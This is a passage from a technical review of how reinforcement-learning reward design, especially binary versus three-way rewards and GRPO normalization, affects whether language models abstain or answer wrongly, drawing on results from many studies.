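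| Hugging Face, TRL | no filter | keeps it |

A variance filter can be riskier than *DAPO*'s filter because it keeps an all-wrong group whenever the rewards differ for any reason, including a formatting bonus or a length penalty. Suppose a boxed answer earns an extra 0.1, and a group contains seven boxed wrong numbers and one refusal in plain prose. The rewards are 0.1 for each wrong number and 0 for the refusal. After GRPO divides by their tiny standard deviation, each wrong number gets +0.38 and the refusal gets −2.65. Despite the small bonus, the update pushes against declining as hard as it would push towards a lone correct answer. *DAPO*'s filter would have discarded this group. A designer who switches to a variance filter should first make sure that a refusal can earn the formatting bonus too.

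### Getting a signal from all-wrong groups

Most researchers who study all-wrong groups want the model to learn something from the computation used to generate them. Their methods differ in how they treat a refusal.

#### Sampling until an answer is right

In *Reinforce-Ada*, Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that many groups of sampled answers are all wrong only because the model had too few attempts. On one set of problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26.5% in a single attempt and 81.3% within 256. One version of their method keeps sampling a problem until it has a set number of correct answers. Training converged up to twice as fast as with GRPO on the same total sampling budget.

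AERO, the method of Zhang, Han and colleagues, starts with eight attempts at each problem. If all of them fail, it adds a couple at a time until one succeeds or it reaches its limit. AERO used about 48% less computation than GRPO and gave slightly better accuracy. But much of the saving came from updating on fewer responses, about 4.6 per problem instead of 16, so we can't infer much from these results about the value of the problems solved only after extra attempts.

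In *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), the model restarts from a partial solution, made up of the opening steps it wrote with the least uncertainty. Combined with a bonus for unusual correct solutions, this raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 47.1% to 52.0%. Restarting alone raised accuracy by only 0.9 points and lowered the share of problems solved within 16 attempts by 1.2 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from the bonus, which only correct responses can earn.

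Extra sampling can end up penalizing abstention, because once a group contains a correct answer, the refusals in it have a negative advantage instead of zero. This is reasonable if more effort would usually have solved the problem. But about 19% of the problems in Xiong and colleagues' test remained unsolved after 256 attempts. For those, more sampling under a binary reward only produces a larger group of zeros.

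#### Penalizing every response

Nie and colleagues replace the group's mean with a fixed reference. Their "Sign" advantage is 2r − 1, so a correct response always gets +1 and any other response gets −1. Making failed responses less likely leaves more probability for the others, including correct ones. They prove that the average update from all-wrong groups raises the chance that at least one of G attempts will succeed.

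| Group size | Accuracy with group-relative advantages | Accuracy with the Sign advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| 8 | 81.7% | 85.8% |

With groups of four, changing the advantages gives a 45-point gain, but doubling the group size instead gives an even larger one. The starting score of 25.5% is surprisingly low for a 9-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems, given that Song and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B reached 90% on the same test after ordinary training. Some of the early failures may have been answers that the grader couldn't extract, a problem that a model could learn to fix from almost any signal. The gain with groups of eight is probably a better measure of what the method adds.

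The proof treats every response that isn't correct as a failure, so a refusal gets −1, the same as a wrong answer. GRPO doesn't penalize refusals when every response in the group fails, but the Sign advantage does, so it discourages the model from declining even on problems it never solves.

AERO does something similar but milder with groups that stay all-wrong after the extra attempts. It adds one success and one failure to the count, so after 16 failures it estimates a success rate of 1/18, or about 6%, instead of 0. Each response's reward of 0 is then slightly below the estimate, so each gets a small negative advantage, whether it declined or gave a wrong number.

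#### Weighting by confidence

Other methods vary the penalty within or between responses, including two described in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026). RL-ZVP bases its advantages on token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was about each next word. LENS penalizes a wrong answer more when the model was more confident in it.

*Beyond Entropy* (2026) compares RL-ZVP with its own method, CPO, by training only on groups in which every answer gets the same reward, so all advantages are zero. CPO uses a different token-level signal, which is intended to track how likely each token is to be correct. It scored 3.2% higher on average. The comparison shows that such groups can contain usable information about reasoning, but it doesn't measure refusals.

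LENS best suits a designer who cares about honesty, because it penalizes hesitant errors less than confident ones. But if the grader counts a refusal as wrong, a model that is confident it should decline could receive the larger penalty. RL-ZVP's effect on a refusal would depend on how predictable the wording was, which has little to do with whether declining was sensible.

Yu and colleagues compare the trained model with a reference model. When every answer is wrong, their method penalizes tokens that have become more likely than in the reference and mildly rewards those that have become less likely. If earlier training had made refusals rarer, this rule might slow their disappearance. That would be a side effect, and it would apply equally to any other wording that had become rarer.

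Their measurements also show that penalizing whole responses penalizes correct reasoning within them. Among incorrectly answered problems, 51.5% of the reasoning steps were correct but still received negative advantages. Correct steps in a response that ended in "I don't know" would be penalized in the same way.

#### Learning from a stronger model

A teacher model can supply the correct answer that the group lacks. ReLIFT, also described in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, alternates reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions to the hardest questions. On text benchmarks, Qwen3.5-2B scored 45.3 before training, 47.1 with ReLIFT and 47.5 with RL-ZVP, so the teacher's solutions gave no clear advantage over RL-ZVP there. The solutions also don't show the model when to decline a question.

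#### Combining a fixed reference with three rewards

A fixed reference could support abstention if the reward had three values, such as +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for an error. The simplest version would use this reward directly as the advantage. In a group with no correct answers, the update would then push down only the errors, and some of the probability they lost would go to refusals. A group made up entirely of refusals would produce no update. Nie and colleagues tested only right-or-wrong rewards, so it is not known how well this would work.

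## Experiments that change only the reward for abstaining

Researchers can test whether the binary reward makes models stop declining by comparing two training runs that differ only in the reward for abstaining. The Hallucination Tax experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because its remedy changed both the training problems and the reward. *TruthRL*, from researchers at Meta and two American universities, makes a cleaner comparison.

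### Two runs that differ in one reward

The researchers used GRPO to train two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to answer factual questions from the CRAG benchmark. They then tested the models on CRAG and on three benchmarks not used in training: NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. They ran every test twice, once with the model answering from memory and once with retrieved documents in the prompt, up to 50 web pages per question for CRAG.

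The prompt tells the model to answer "I don't know" if it is uncertain and "invalid question" if the question rests on a false premise, so abstentions in this experiment mainly reflect missing knowledge, not false premises. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, compares each answer with a reference answer.

In both runs a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. An abstention earns −1 in the binary run and 0 in the three-way run.

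*TruthRL* reports the shares of right and wrong answers, and whatever remains is abstention. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, answering from memory:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, among questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none, prompt only | 30.6% | 48.1% | 21.3% | 39% |
| supervised fine-tuning | 24.3% | 75.7% | 0.0% | 24% |
| binary reward | 35.3% | 64.5% | 0.2% | 35% |
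| three-way reward | 24.9% | 8.7% | 66.4% | 74% |

The untrained model declined about a fifth of the questions. Binary-reward training removed nearly all of those refusals, even though the prompt still gave the model the option to decline. Three-way training roughly tripled the number of refusals compared with the untrained model.

Training with the three-way reward also lowered the model's accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, leaving it 10.4 points below that of the model trained with the binary reward. The next table compares the two rewards' average results across all four benchmarks.

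| Model and setting | Declined, binary | Declined, three-way | Right, binary | Right, three-way | Wrong, binary | Wrong, three-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, from memory | 0.8% | 68.5% | 28.6% | 18.6% | 70.6% | 12.9% |
| Llama, from memory | 0.0% | 48.5% | 36.7% | 31.0% | 63.3% | 20.5% |
| Qwen, with documents | 2.0% | 47.8% | 47.9% | 37.6% | 50.1% | 14.6% |
| Llama, with documents | 0.1% | 36.8% | 52.2% | 44.4% | 47.7% | 18.8% |

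Per hundred questions, the model trained with the three-way reward gives 6 to 10 fewer right answers and 29 to 58 fewer wrong ones than the binary model. If it had answered the extra questions it declined as the binary model did, it would have got only about 12–22% of them right. Under the three-way reward, guessing earns more than declining on average only when the chance of being right is above 50%, so declining was the better choice for most of these questions. But 12–22% is an average, and some of the refusals probably replaced answers that the model was likely to get right.

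Results on difficult questions suggest that the three-way Llama model declines selectively. When given documents, it declined 24.0% of all CRAG questions, but 84.5% of a subset that almost no method answered correctly. It got the other 15.5% of that subset wrong. The binary-reward model got nearly all of the subset wrong, but a model that never declines could hardly avoid this, given how the researchers chose the questions.

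The researchers also found that, during three-way training, refusals became more common in groups of sampled responses that otherwise held only wrong answers, and less common in groups with at least one correct answer. A refusal still has a positive advantage if wrong answers outnumber correct ones, as in the earlier group with one correct answer and five wrong ones, so *TruthRL* is not quite accurate when it describes every group with a correct answer as one that penalizes abstention. A designer would still want the fall in refusals, because a correct answer in the group shows that the model can sometimes solve the problem.

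### Raising the reward in steps

If the reward drives abstention, intermediate rewards should produce intermediate amounts of abstention. The researchers trained Llama with two more rewards for abstaining, −0.5 and 0.5, and kept the other rewards the same. If a guess has probability q of being right and the reward for abstaining is a, abstaining has the higher expected reward when q is below (1 + a)/2. The table gives that threshold and the results on CRAG with documents.

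| Reward for abstaining | Declining pays when q is below | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (binary) | 0% | 0.2% | 60.3% | 39.5% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 15.4% | 57.7% | 26.9% |
| 0 (three-way) | 50% | 24.0% | 56.6% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 33.7% | 50.5% | 15.8% |

Abstention rises at every step, which is stronger evidence than a single pair of runs. The accuracy figures also fit the thresholds. Raising the reward from −1 to 0 increased abstention by 23.8 points and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, so only about 16% of the extra abstentions replaced right answers. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 increased abstention by another 9.7 points and lowered accuracy by 6.1 points, so about 63% of those abstentions replaced right answers. The higher reward should make the model also decline questions it has a 50–75% chance of getting right, and 63% is in that range.

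The untrained Llama model declined to answer 7.7% of these questions. Training with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining raised that to 15.4%, so a model can keep abstaining after training even when the reward for it is negative, as long as a wrong answer is rewarded less.

### Supervised training removes abstention too

The supervised models in *TruthRL* never declined a question on any benchmark, with or without documents. Their training data paired every question with an answer and never with "I don't know". Supervised fine-tuning uses no rewards or sampled groups, so models can stop abstaining without reinforcement learning.

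Supervised training can also have the opposite effect. For a method called R-Tuning, the researchers replaced the stored answer with "I don't know" on each question the model had failed in all 256 attempts. Qwen then declined 79% of the questions it had to answer from memory, averaged over the four benchmarks, and its accuracy fell from 22.7% to 9.8%.

Reinforcement learning does not always suppress refusals. For the comparison, the researchers trained some models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. From memory, Qwen's average abstention rate stayed at about 16% after this training, and Llama's rose from 15% to 22%.

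Ordinary supervised training and binary-reward training both use a signal that never favours declining, but they affect accuracy differently. From memory, supervised training lowered average accuracy from 22.7% to 21.3% for Qwen and from 32.1% to 24.8% for Llama, while binary-reward training raised it to 28.6% and 36.7%. A team that wants accurate answers therefore has a good reason to prefer the binary reward, although it loses the model's refusals with either method.

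### Abstention can vanish while errors fall

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found a case where a model made fewer mistakes after it stopped declining to answer. They mainly propose a reward that adapts to what the model knows, but they also trained models with a binary reward of 1 or 0. They used GRPO and 19,200 NaturalQuestions examples, and the models answered in at most 64 tokens, without reasoning first.

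Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined 6.0% of the test questions before training and none afterwards. Yet its wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7% of questions, because its right answers rose from 38.7% to 56.3%. In the same experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from declining 32.5% of questions to declining none, and its wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63.0%.

Both outcomes follow from the fact that every response is right, wrong or an abstention. The three shares add up to 100%, so

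change in wrong answers = abstentions lost − right answers gained.

Errors rise if abstentions fall by more than right answers increase, and fall otherwise. The table shows these changes, in percentage points, for two sets of binary-reward runs. Gao and colleagues trained on NaturalQuestions. *TruthRL* used CRAG, and the table gives its average results over four benchmarks.

| Binary-reward run | Abstentions lost | Right answers gained | Change in wrong answers |
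|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NaturalQuestions | 6.0 | 17.6 | −11.6 |
| Qwen, NaturalQuestions | 32.5 | 14.0 | +18.5 |
| Llama, CRAG, from memory | 14.8 | 4.6 | +10.2 |
| Qwen, CRAG, from memory | 15.1 | 5.9 | +9.2 |
| Llama, CRAG, with documents | 8.1 | 14.5 | −6.4 |
| Qwen, CRAG, with documents | 12.9 | 9.3 | +3.6 |

Abstention nearly disappears in all six runs. Errors rise in four and fall in the other two, where the model abstained least at the start and gained the most accuracy.

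Answering more questions can explain only part of the gain in accuracy. In the NaturalQuestions run, Llama had declined only 6.0% of questions before training, so at least 11.6 points of its 17.6-point gain must have come from questions it used to get wrong. Training may have helped it recall facts or phrase short answers in a form the judge accepts.

Binary-reward training made Llama more reliable by one standard, since the trained model gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But it also no longer abstains, so users get no warning about the 43.7% of questions it gets wrong. Evaluations need separate figures for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions to show both effects, because the error rate alone hides the lost warnings and the abstention rate alone hides the better answers.

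The binary-reward models also abstain less on questions outside their training set. Gao and colleagues tested them on trivia, biomedical questions and multiple-choice science, and the models never abstained. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Qwen's abstention rate fell from 5.8% to 0.1%.

### Reasoning models and their bases

Another test for the effect compares released reasoning models with the models they came from. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some concern unsolved problems or events too recent for the model to know about, and others rest on false premises or lack a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give it. A language model judges whether each response abstains, counting expressions of uncertainty and requests for clarification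 as well as plain refusals. Its judgments agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B (compared with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct) and s1.1 32B (compared with Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct), abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts. They did worse even in mathematics and science, the fields their training emphasised. When s1.1 had more tokens to reason with, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same or fell.

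This comparison provides little direct evidence about verifiable rewards, because neither reasoning model was trained with them. DeepSeek made its distilled model by fine-tuning Llama on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and the developers of s1.1 fine-tuned Qwen in much the same way. Both models may have learned behaviors that DeepSeek-R1 acquired from its rewards. But supervised training on worked solutions can also remove abstention without any rewards, as happened with the supervised models in *TruthRL*.

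Kirichenko and colleagues come closer with Tulu 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. The model abstained less after the verifiable-reward stage than just before it, and the results were consistent for a 70-billion-parameter version. Only that stage separates the two checkpoints, so something in it must be responsible. It could be the reward or the problems, which all have checkable answers. Finding out which would require running the same stage again with a different reward for abstaining.

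The verifiable-reward stage reduced abstention, but on questions that lack a necessary detail, the sharpest fall came during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, using six newer pairs of models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning models were again worse at abstaining relative to how well they answered. The paper attributes the gap to reasoning fine-tuning, which is plausible, but the two models in a pair can also differ in their data and in several stages of training, and at least one of the reasoning models was trained by distillation.

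The same researchers then trained four reasoning models with GRPO on a mixture of about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions. One reward scored only accuracy and counted abstaining on an unanswerable question as correct. Abstention improved in all four models, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by only about 2 points. So even after a model has been trained to reason, reinforcement learning can bring refusals back if it rewards them.

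Reasoning models also often detect that information is missing. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models first mentioned the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues found expressions of doubt in the reasoning of models that went on to give a definite answer. We would expect this behavior if training had rewarded the final answer and given no credit for acting on the doubt, but imitating a model with the same habit would also produce it.

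### How far the results carry to frontier models

The experiments with a binary-reward run used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *TruthRL* includes larger models, but only before training and after three-way training:

| Model, on CRAG | Declined, before → after | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7% → 24.0% | 48.8% → 56.6% | 43.5% → 19.4% |
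| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.7% → 23.6% | 56.2% → 58.2% | 27.1% → 18.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.1% → 24.8% | 58.5% → 57.9% | 26.4% → 17.3% |

The three-way reward still increases abstention in the larger models, with little loss of accuracy, but it changes them less because they start with fewer errors that refusals could replace. There was no binary-reward run for these models, so the figures don't show whether the usual reward would have removed the refusals they started with.

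The payoff argument doesn't depend on model size, but a frontier model goes through many kinds of training, and a stage that rewards the answers people prefer, for example, could restore refusals that another stage removed. Finished models decline at very different rates. On the same four benchmarks, OpenAI's o3 declined 0.6% of questions on average and GPT-5 declined 6.6%. Large-scale training for reasoning doesn't have to eliminate abstention, since gpt-5-thinking-mini declined many questions on SimpleQA.

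Outsiders would need to know how training rewarded abstention to connect such differences to the reward. The reports on two open models, Tulu 3 and DeepSeek-R1, describe their rewards for verifiable tasks, and neither reward scheme gives abstention its own value. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, an article about RLCR, says the method behind OpenAI's o1 similarly rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones, with nothing in between, though this description comes from MIT rather than OpenAI.

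Other statements describe the behaviour developers want or how they test for it. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's Model Spec, its guidelines for model behaviour, ranks expressing uncertainty above giving confident information that may be wrong. AInauten News' *Claude's new model is more 'honest' when it messes up* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.8 to flag uncertainties, but it describes no reward. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the main score on factual questions was correct answers minus incorrect ones, which is a three-way score with an error penalty of 1. A developer that uses such a score to choose between versions of a model has a reason to prefer one that abstains over one that answers wrongly, but the training reward could still be binary.

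Recent test results show why a single score isn't enough to judge these models either. *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy of any model on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, but ranked 15th on the part of the test that measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining.

Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower. A lower reward for abstaining could produce this pattern, but so could different training data or a different mix of training stages.

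## Setting a reward for abstention

Setting a reward for abstention also sets how confident the model should be before it answers. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, this threshold depends on the reward a for abstaining and the penalty λ for a wrong answer.

### The answering threshold

Let q again be the chance that the model's answer is right. An answer earns 1 with probability q and loses λ otherwise, so on average it earns

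q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ.

An abstention always earns a. Answering has the higher expected reward when (1 + λ)q − λ is greater than a, which means

q > (λ + a) / (1 + λ).

| Penalty λ | Reward a for abstaining | Answer when q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (always answer) |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The first row is the ordinary binary reward. Bottman and Oblomkov trace the general rule to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied when a classifier should reject a case instead of labelling it.

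Different rewards can set the same threshold, because adding a constant to all three, or multiplying all three by a positive number, doesn't change which choice is better. Rewards of 1, 0.3 and −1 give a threshold of 0.65, and so do rewards of 1, 0 and −1.86. A designer can therefore leave a at 0 and choose only the penalty. For a threshold t, the penalty is

λ = t / (1 − t),

so a threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9, and a threshold of 0.99 needs a penalty of 99.

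The threshold is the lowest chance of success at which the model should answer, so its accuracy on the questions it answers should be higher than the threshold. If its chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a threshold of 0.5 would give 75% accuracy on those questions. The chance of success, q, also varies between attempts at the same problem. A model that has found and checked a solution to the blackboard problem has a high q, but in another attempt it may run into a contradiction and have only a guess.

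Three groups of researchers have tested whether trained models follow this rule by varying the penalty or the reward for abstaining.

### Logic puzzles and competition problems

Mohamadi and colleagues call their method Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles, each with five to seven islanders. Abstaining earned 0 in all six runs. The penalty for a wrong answer was 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20, depending on the run, and almost everything else stayed the same.

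With no penalty, the model declined almost no puzzles and got about 84% right. With a penalty of 1, it got 77.5% right, declined 19.5%, and got the other 3% wrong. Its accuracy on the puzzles it answered was about 95%, rising to 97% with a penalty of 2 and above 99% with a penalty of 10. With a penalty of 20, the model stopped answering altogether.

The models also chose sensibly which puzzles to decline. Without being told which puzzles were hard, those trained with penalties from 1 to 10 learned to decline roughly 5–15% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones, which contain more nested "if" statements.

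An accuracy of 95% can be consistent with a threshold of 0.5, because the model's chance of being right may well have been below one half in the attempts it gave up on. It could still solve many of the same puzzles on another attempt. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked the model trained with a penalty of 1 again each time it declined, up to 64 attempts in all, its right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and its abstentions fell to 0.5%. About 79% of the newly answered puzzles were therefore right. But these answers came from attempts in which the model had found a solution it was willing to give, so they don't show how likely it was to be right when it declined.

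The second set of runs used Qwen3.5-4B and the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The last column of the table shows what share of the extra abstentions in each row, compared with the row above, replaced right answers.

| Penalty | Threshold | Right | Declined | Wrong | Extra abstentions that replaced right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | – |
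| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 14% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 83% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 88% |

If the models followed the rule exactly, raising the penalty from 5 to 10 would add abstentions only on problems with a chance of success between 0.83 and 0.91. The observed 88% is in that range, and the steps from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 5 also fit. The step from 1 to 2 doesn't, since 90% is well above the expected 50–67%, but it involves only about 2% of the problems, and two separate training runs could easily differ by that much.

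The matching penalty may not give the best model, even when results roughly fit the rule. Going by the rates in the table, the model trained with a penalty of 1 scores highest whether an error loses 1, 2 or 5 points. The models trained with penalties of 2 and 5 gave up too many right answers for the few errors they avoided. A designer might therefore train models with several penalties and compare their scores under the penalty that will apply in use.

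### Medical questions with a fifth option

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept the penalty at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining. They used GRPO to train two small models, Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical entrance exam questions. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite, right | Granite, declined | Qwen, right | Qwen, declined |
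|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4% | 7.0% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0% | 78.0% | 55.7% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41.0% |

Both models abstain more often as the reward for abstaining rises. The first row also fits the rule closely. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, which is exactly the threshold, so even a model that can only guess gains nothing by declining. Both models declined about 7% of the questions before training, when the option was available, and none after training with the first row's reward.

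Granite reacted far more strongly than Qwen, probably because it was less accurate before training. It got about 47% of the questions right, so with a penalty of 1, answering everything would earn slightly less than zero on average. Declining everything was therefore an improvement even when abstaining earned 0. Qwen got about 67% right, so answering everything would earn about 0.35, more than even the highest reward for abstaining. Qwen could improve on that only by declining selectively.

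The test set had only about 100 questions, so a figure near 50% could be off by ten percentage points. A sample of this size is enough to show the trend but not to check whether each abstention was on the correct side of the threshold.

### Rewarding a response that the model never gives

Jha and colleagues also trained Granite on open-ended mathematics, with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining. The model never declined, and it got 66% of the problems right. Declining had the higher expected reward whenever the chance of a correct answer was below 0.375, so the model should have declined at least the problems it had little chance of solving.

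The cause was a lack of abstentions to reinforce. The prompt included an instruction to answer only if certain and otherwise to box "I Don't Know", but before training the model abstained in only 0.03% of its responses. At that rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight responses contains an abstention.

The researchers supplied the missing examples by adding a stage of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. In one version, they replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" on the questions the model had got wrong, as in R-Tuning. After this, the reward did control abstention in mathematics. The model declined 5.4% of the problems when the reward for abstaining was −0.95, 44.4% when it was −0.5 and 96.1% when it was 0.

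But the supervised stage seems to have damaged the model's mathematical ability. With a reward of −0.95, it answered nearly everything but got only 25.2% right, compared with 66% for the model that skipped this stage. Another version of this stage replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". With a reward of −0.5, the resulting model got 35% right and 26% wrong and declined 39%. Jha and colleagues describe this as halving the errors for a loss of about ten points of accuracy, but their comparison is with the untrained model. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, it lost 31 points of right answers and avoided only 8 points of wrong ones.

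They suggest putting "I don't know" in a smaller share of the supervised examples, perhaps 10–20%. Changing the prompt may sometimes be enough. In Mohamadi and colleagues' MATH runs, the models did learn to decline open-ended problems. The prompt listed the three rewards and told the model to decide whether to solve or abstain, which may have produced enough abstentions for training to reinforce.

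### Grade-school problems on both sides of the threshold

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov use a model's starting accuracy to predict which penalties for wrong answers will make it stop answering. They test this on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Before training, 70.1% of the model's answers were correct. At that accuracy, answering everything earns an average reward of zero, the same as declining everything, when the penalty is 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. Declining everything earns more only if the penalty is higher.

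They trained the model for 100 steps with penalties on both sides of this value, then tested it on 500 new problems:

| Penalty | Compared with 2.34 | Threshold | Declined after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | one quarter | 0.37 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.8 times | 0.65 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 times | 0.75 | 6% |
| 9.38 | four times | 0.90 | 99% or more (two runs) |

The untrained model had declined 2% of the problems, so the two lower penalties changed very little. At four times the predicted value, the model declined almost every problem, including all those it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

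In the run with a penalty of 2.93, the model got better at mathematics during training. Within 40 steps, its accuracy on the training problems it answered passed 75%, which made answering worthwhile again. This may explain why it still answered 94% of the problems, which seems to contradict the prediction. Selective declining doesn't explain the improvement, because accuracy rose in much the same way with the lowest penalty, where the model hardly declined at all. A prediction based on starting accuracy can therefore be slightly too low for a model that is still improving.

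The experiment supports the rule for the problem set as a whole but not for individual problems. With a penalty of 1.88, the model should have declined the problems it had less than a 65% chance of solving, but it answered most of them. With a penalty of 9.38, it should have kept answering the problems it always solved. It mostly behaved as if making a single decision for the whole set. With a penalty of 2.93, it was somewhat more selective, declining 11% of the problems it had originally solved at most five times in eight and 1% of the rest.

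The puzzle models of Mohamadi and colleagues were much more selective, which may be because they saw about 12 times as many prompts during training. The type of problem could also explain the result, since a puzzle full of nested conditions is visibly harder than one without them, whereas a difficult grade-school problem can look much like an easy one.

### How the size of the penalty disappears

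Bottman and Oblomkov calculated advantages by subtracting the group's mean reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. Mohamadi and colleagues did the same, using Dr. GRPO. Standard GRPO includes the division, which can keep the size of the penalty from affecting the update.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, give the derivation. Suppose that a group contains only two different rewards. A share ρ of the responses earns the higher reward, H, and the rest earn the lower one, L. The mean and standard deviation are

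mean = ρH + (1 − ρ)L

standard deviation = (H − L)√(ρ(1 − ρ)).

A response with the higher reward is (1 − ρ)(H − L) above the mean, and one with the lower reward is ρ(H − L) below it. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels H − L, which leaves the same advantages as a binary reward:

- √((1 − ρ)/ρ) for the higher reward
- −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)) for the lower reward.

Only the proportions are left, so in the earlier group with two abstentions and six wrong answers, the advantages are the same whether the penalty for an error is 0.1, 1 or 100 points. The order of the rewards stays the same, so the update still favours declining over answering wrongly. But it no longer reflects the size of the penalty, which the threshold depends on.

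The size of the penalty can affect the advantages only in groups that contain at least one right answer, one wrong answer and one abstention. He and colleagues found that such groups were rare in their training runs and became rarer. Eventually, every response in most groups earned the same reward, and most of the other groups had only two different rewards. Sampling 16 responses per problem instead of 8 didn't fix this, and it roughly doubled the compute needed to generate responses.

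### When every penalty acts like a penalty of one

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, work out which threshold the model learns instead when it rarely answers. Suppose that a group of G responses contains one answer and G − 1 abstentions. After the division, that answer has an advantage of √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong. For a group of eight these are +2.65 and −2.65, whatever the penalty. The average advantage of answering is therefore

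q√(G − 1) − (1 − q)√(G − 1) = (2q − 1)√(G − 1),

which is positive when q is above one half. The designer may have set a penalty of 4.5, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.82, but the update treats it as a penalty of 1. It encourages the model to answer questions on which its chance is between 0.5 and 0.82, although under the designer's own rewards those answers lose points on average. A penalty below 1 has the opposite problem, because the model learns to decline questions that it should answer.

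This applies when the model answers less than about one time in G. When it answers more often, larger penalties have some effect again. For questions between the two thresholds, training then pushes the answer rate down when it is high and up when it is low, so the model should settle at answering roughly one time in G. The group size would then determine how often the model declines.

Che and colleagues checked the formula by enumerating every possible group for penalties of 1, 2, 4.5 and 9. They also trained a small answer-or-decline component on top of a frozen Qwen2.5-1.5B. In that training, the size of the penalty made no difference to the update when answers were rare. *TruthRL* used a penalty of 1, so this effect would have left its threshold unchanged.

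The division can also reverse the incentive when abstentions are the rare response. Take a penalty of 9, so that the threshold is 0.9, and a problem the model gets right 80% of the time. The model should decline. Now consider groups of eight with one abstention and seven answers:

- In 21% of these groups, all seven answers are right. The rewards differ very little, so the division turns a small disadvantage for the abstention into −2.65.
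- In the rest, at least one answer loses 9 points, which favours the abstention but also makes the standard deviation large. With one wrong answer, the abstention gets only +0.11, and with two it gets +0.38.

The abstention's advantage averages −0.31 over all such groups, so training discourages it. Without the division, the average would be +0.88, and training would encourage it. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated a similar shift for one of their logic tasks, where the division would favour risky attempts with a lower average reward than the safe response. They didn't train a model with the division to check this.

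### One model for many thresholds

A fixed penalty sets the same confidence threshold for every user. Ideally, a user could state the required confidence in the prompt, and the model would decline to answer when its confidence was lower.

Instructions alone did little to make models abstain. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 models from 2024 and 2025 that a wrong answer would lose up to 100 points and that "I don't know" would lose none. On grade-school problems, the models rarely declined at any penalty. On 1,273 medical questions, they never declined, though they got between 6% and 36% of them wrong. A few models did respond to the penalty on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% at 100 points.

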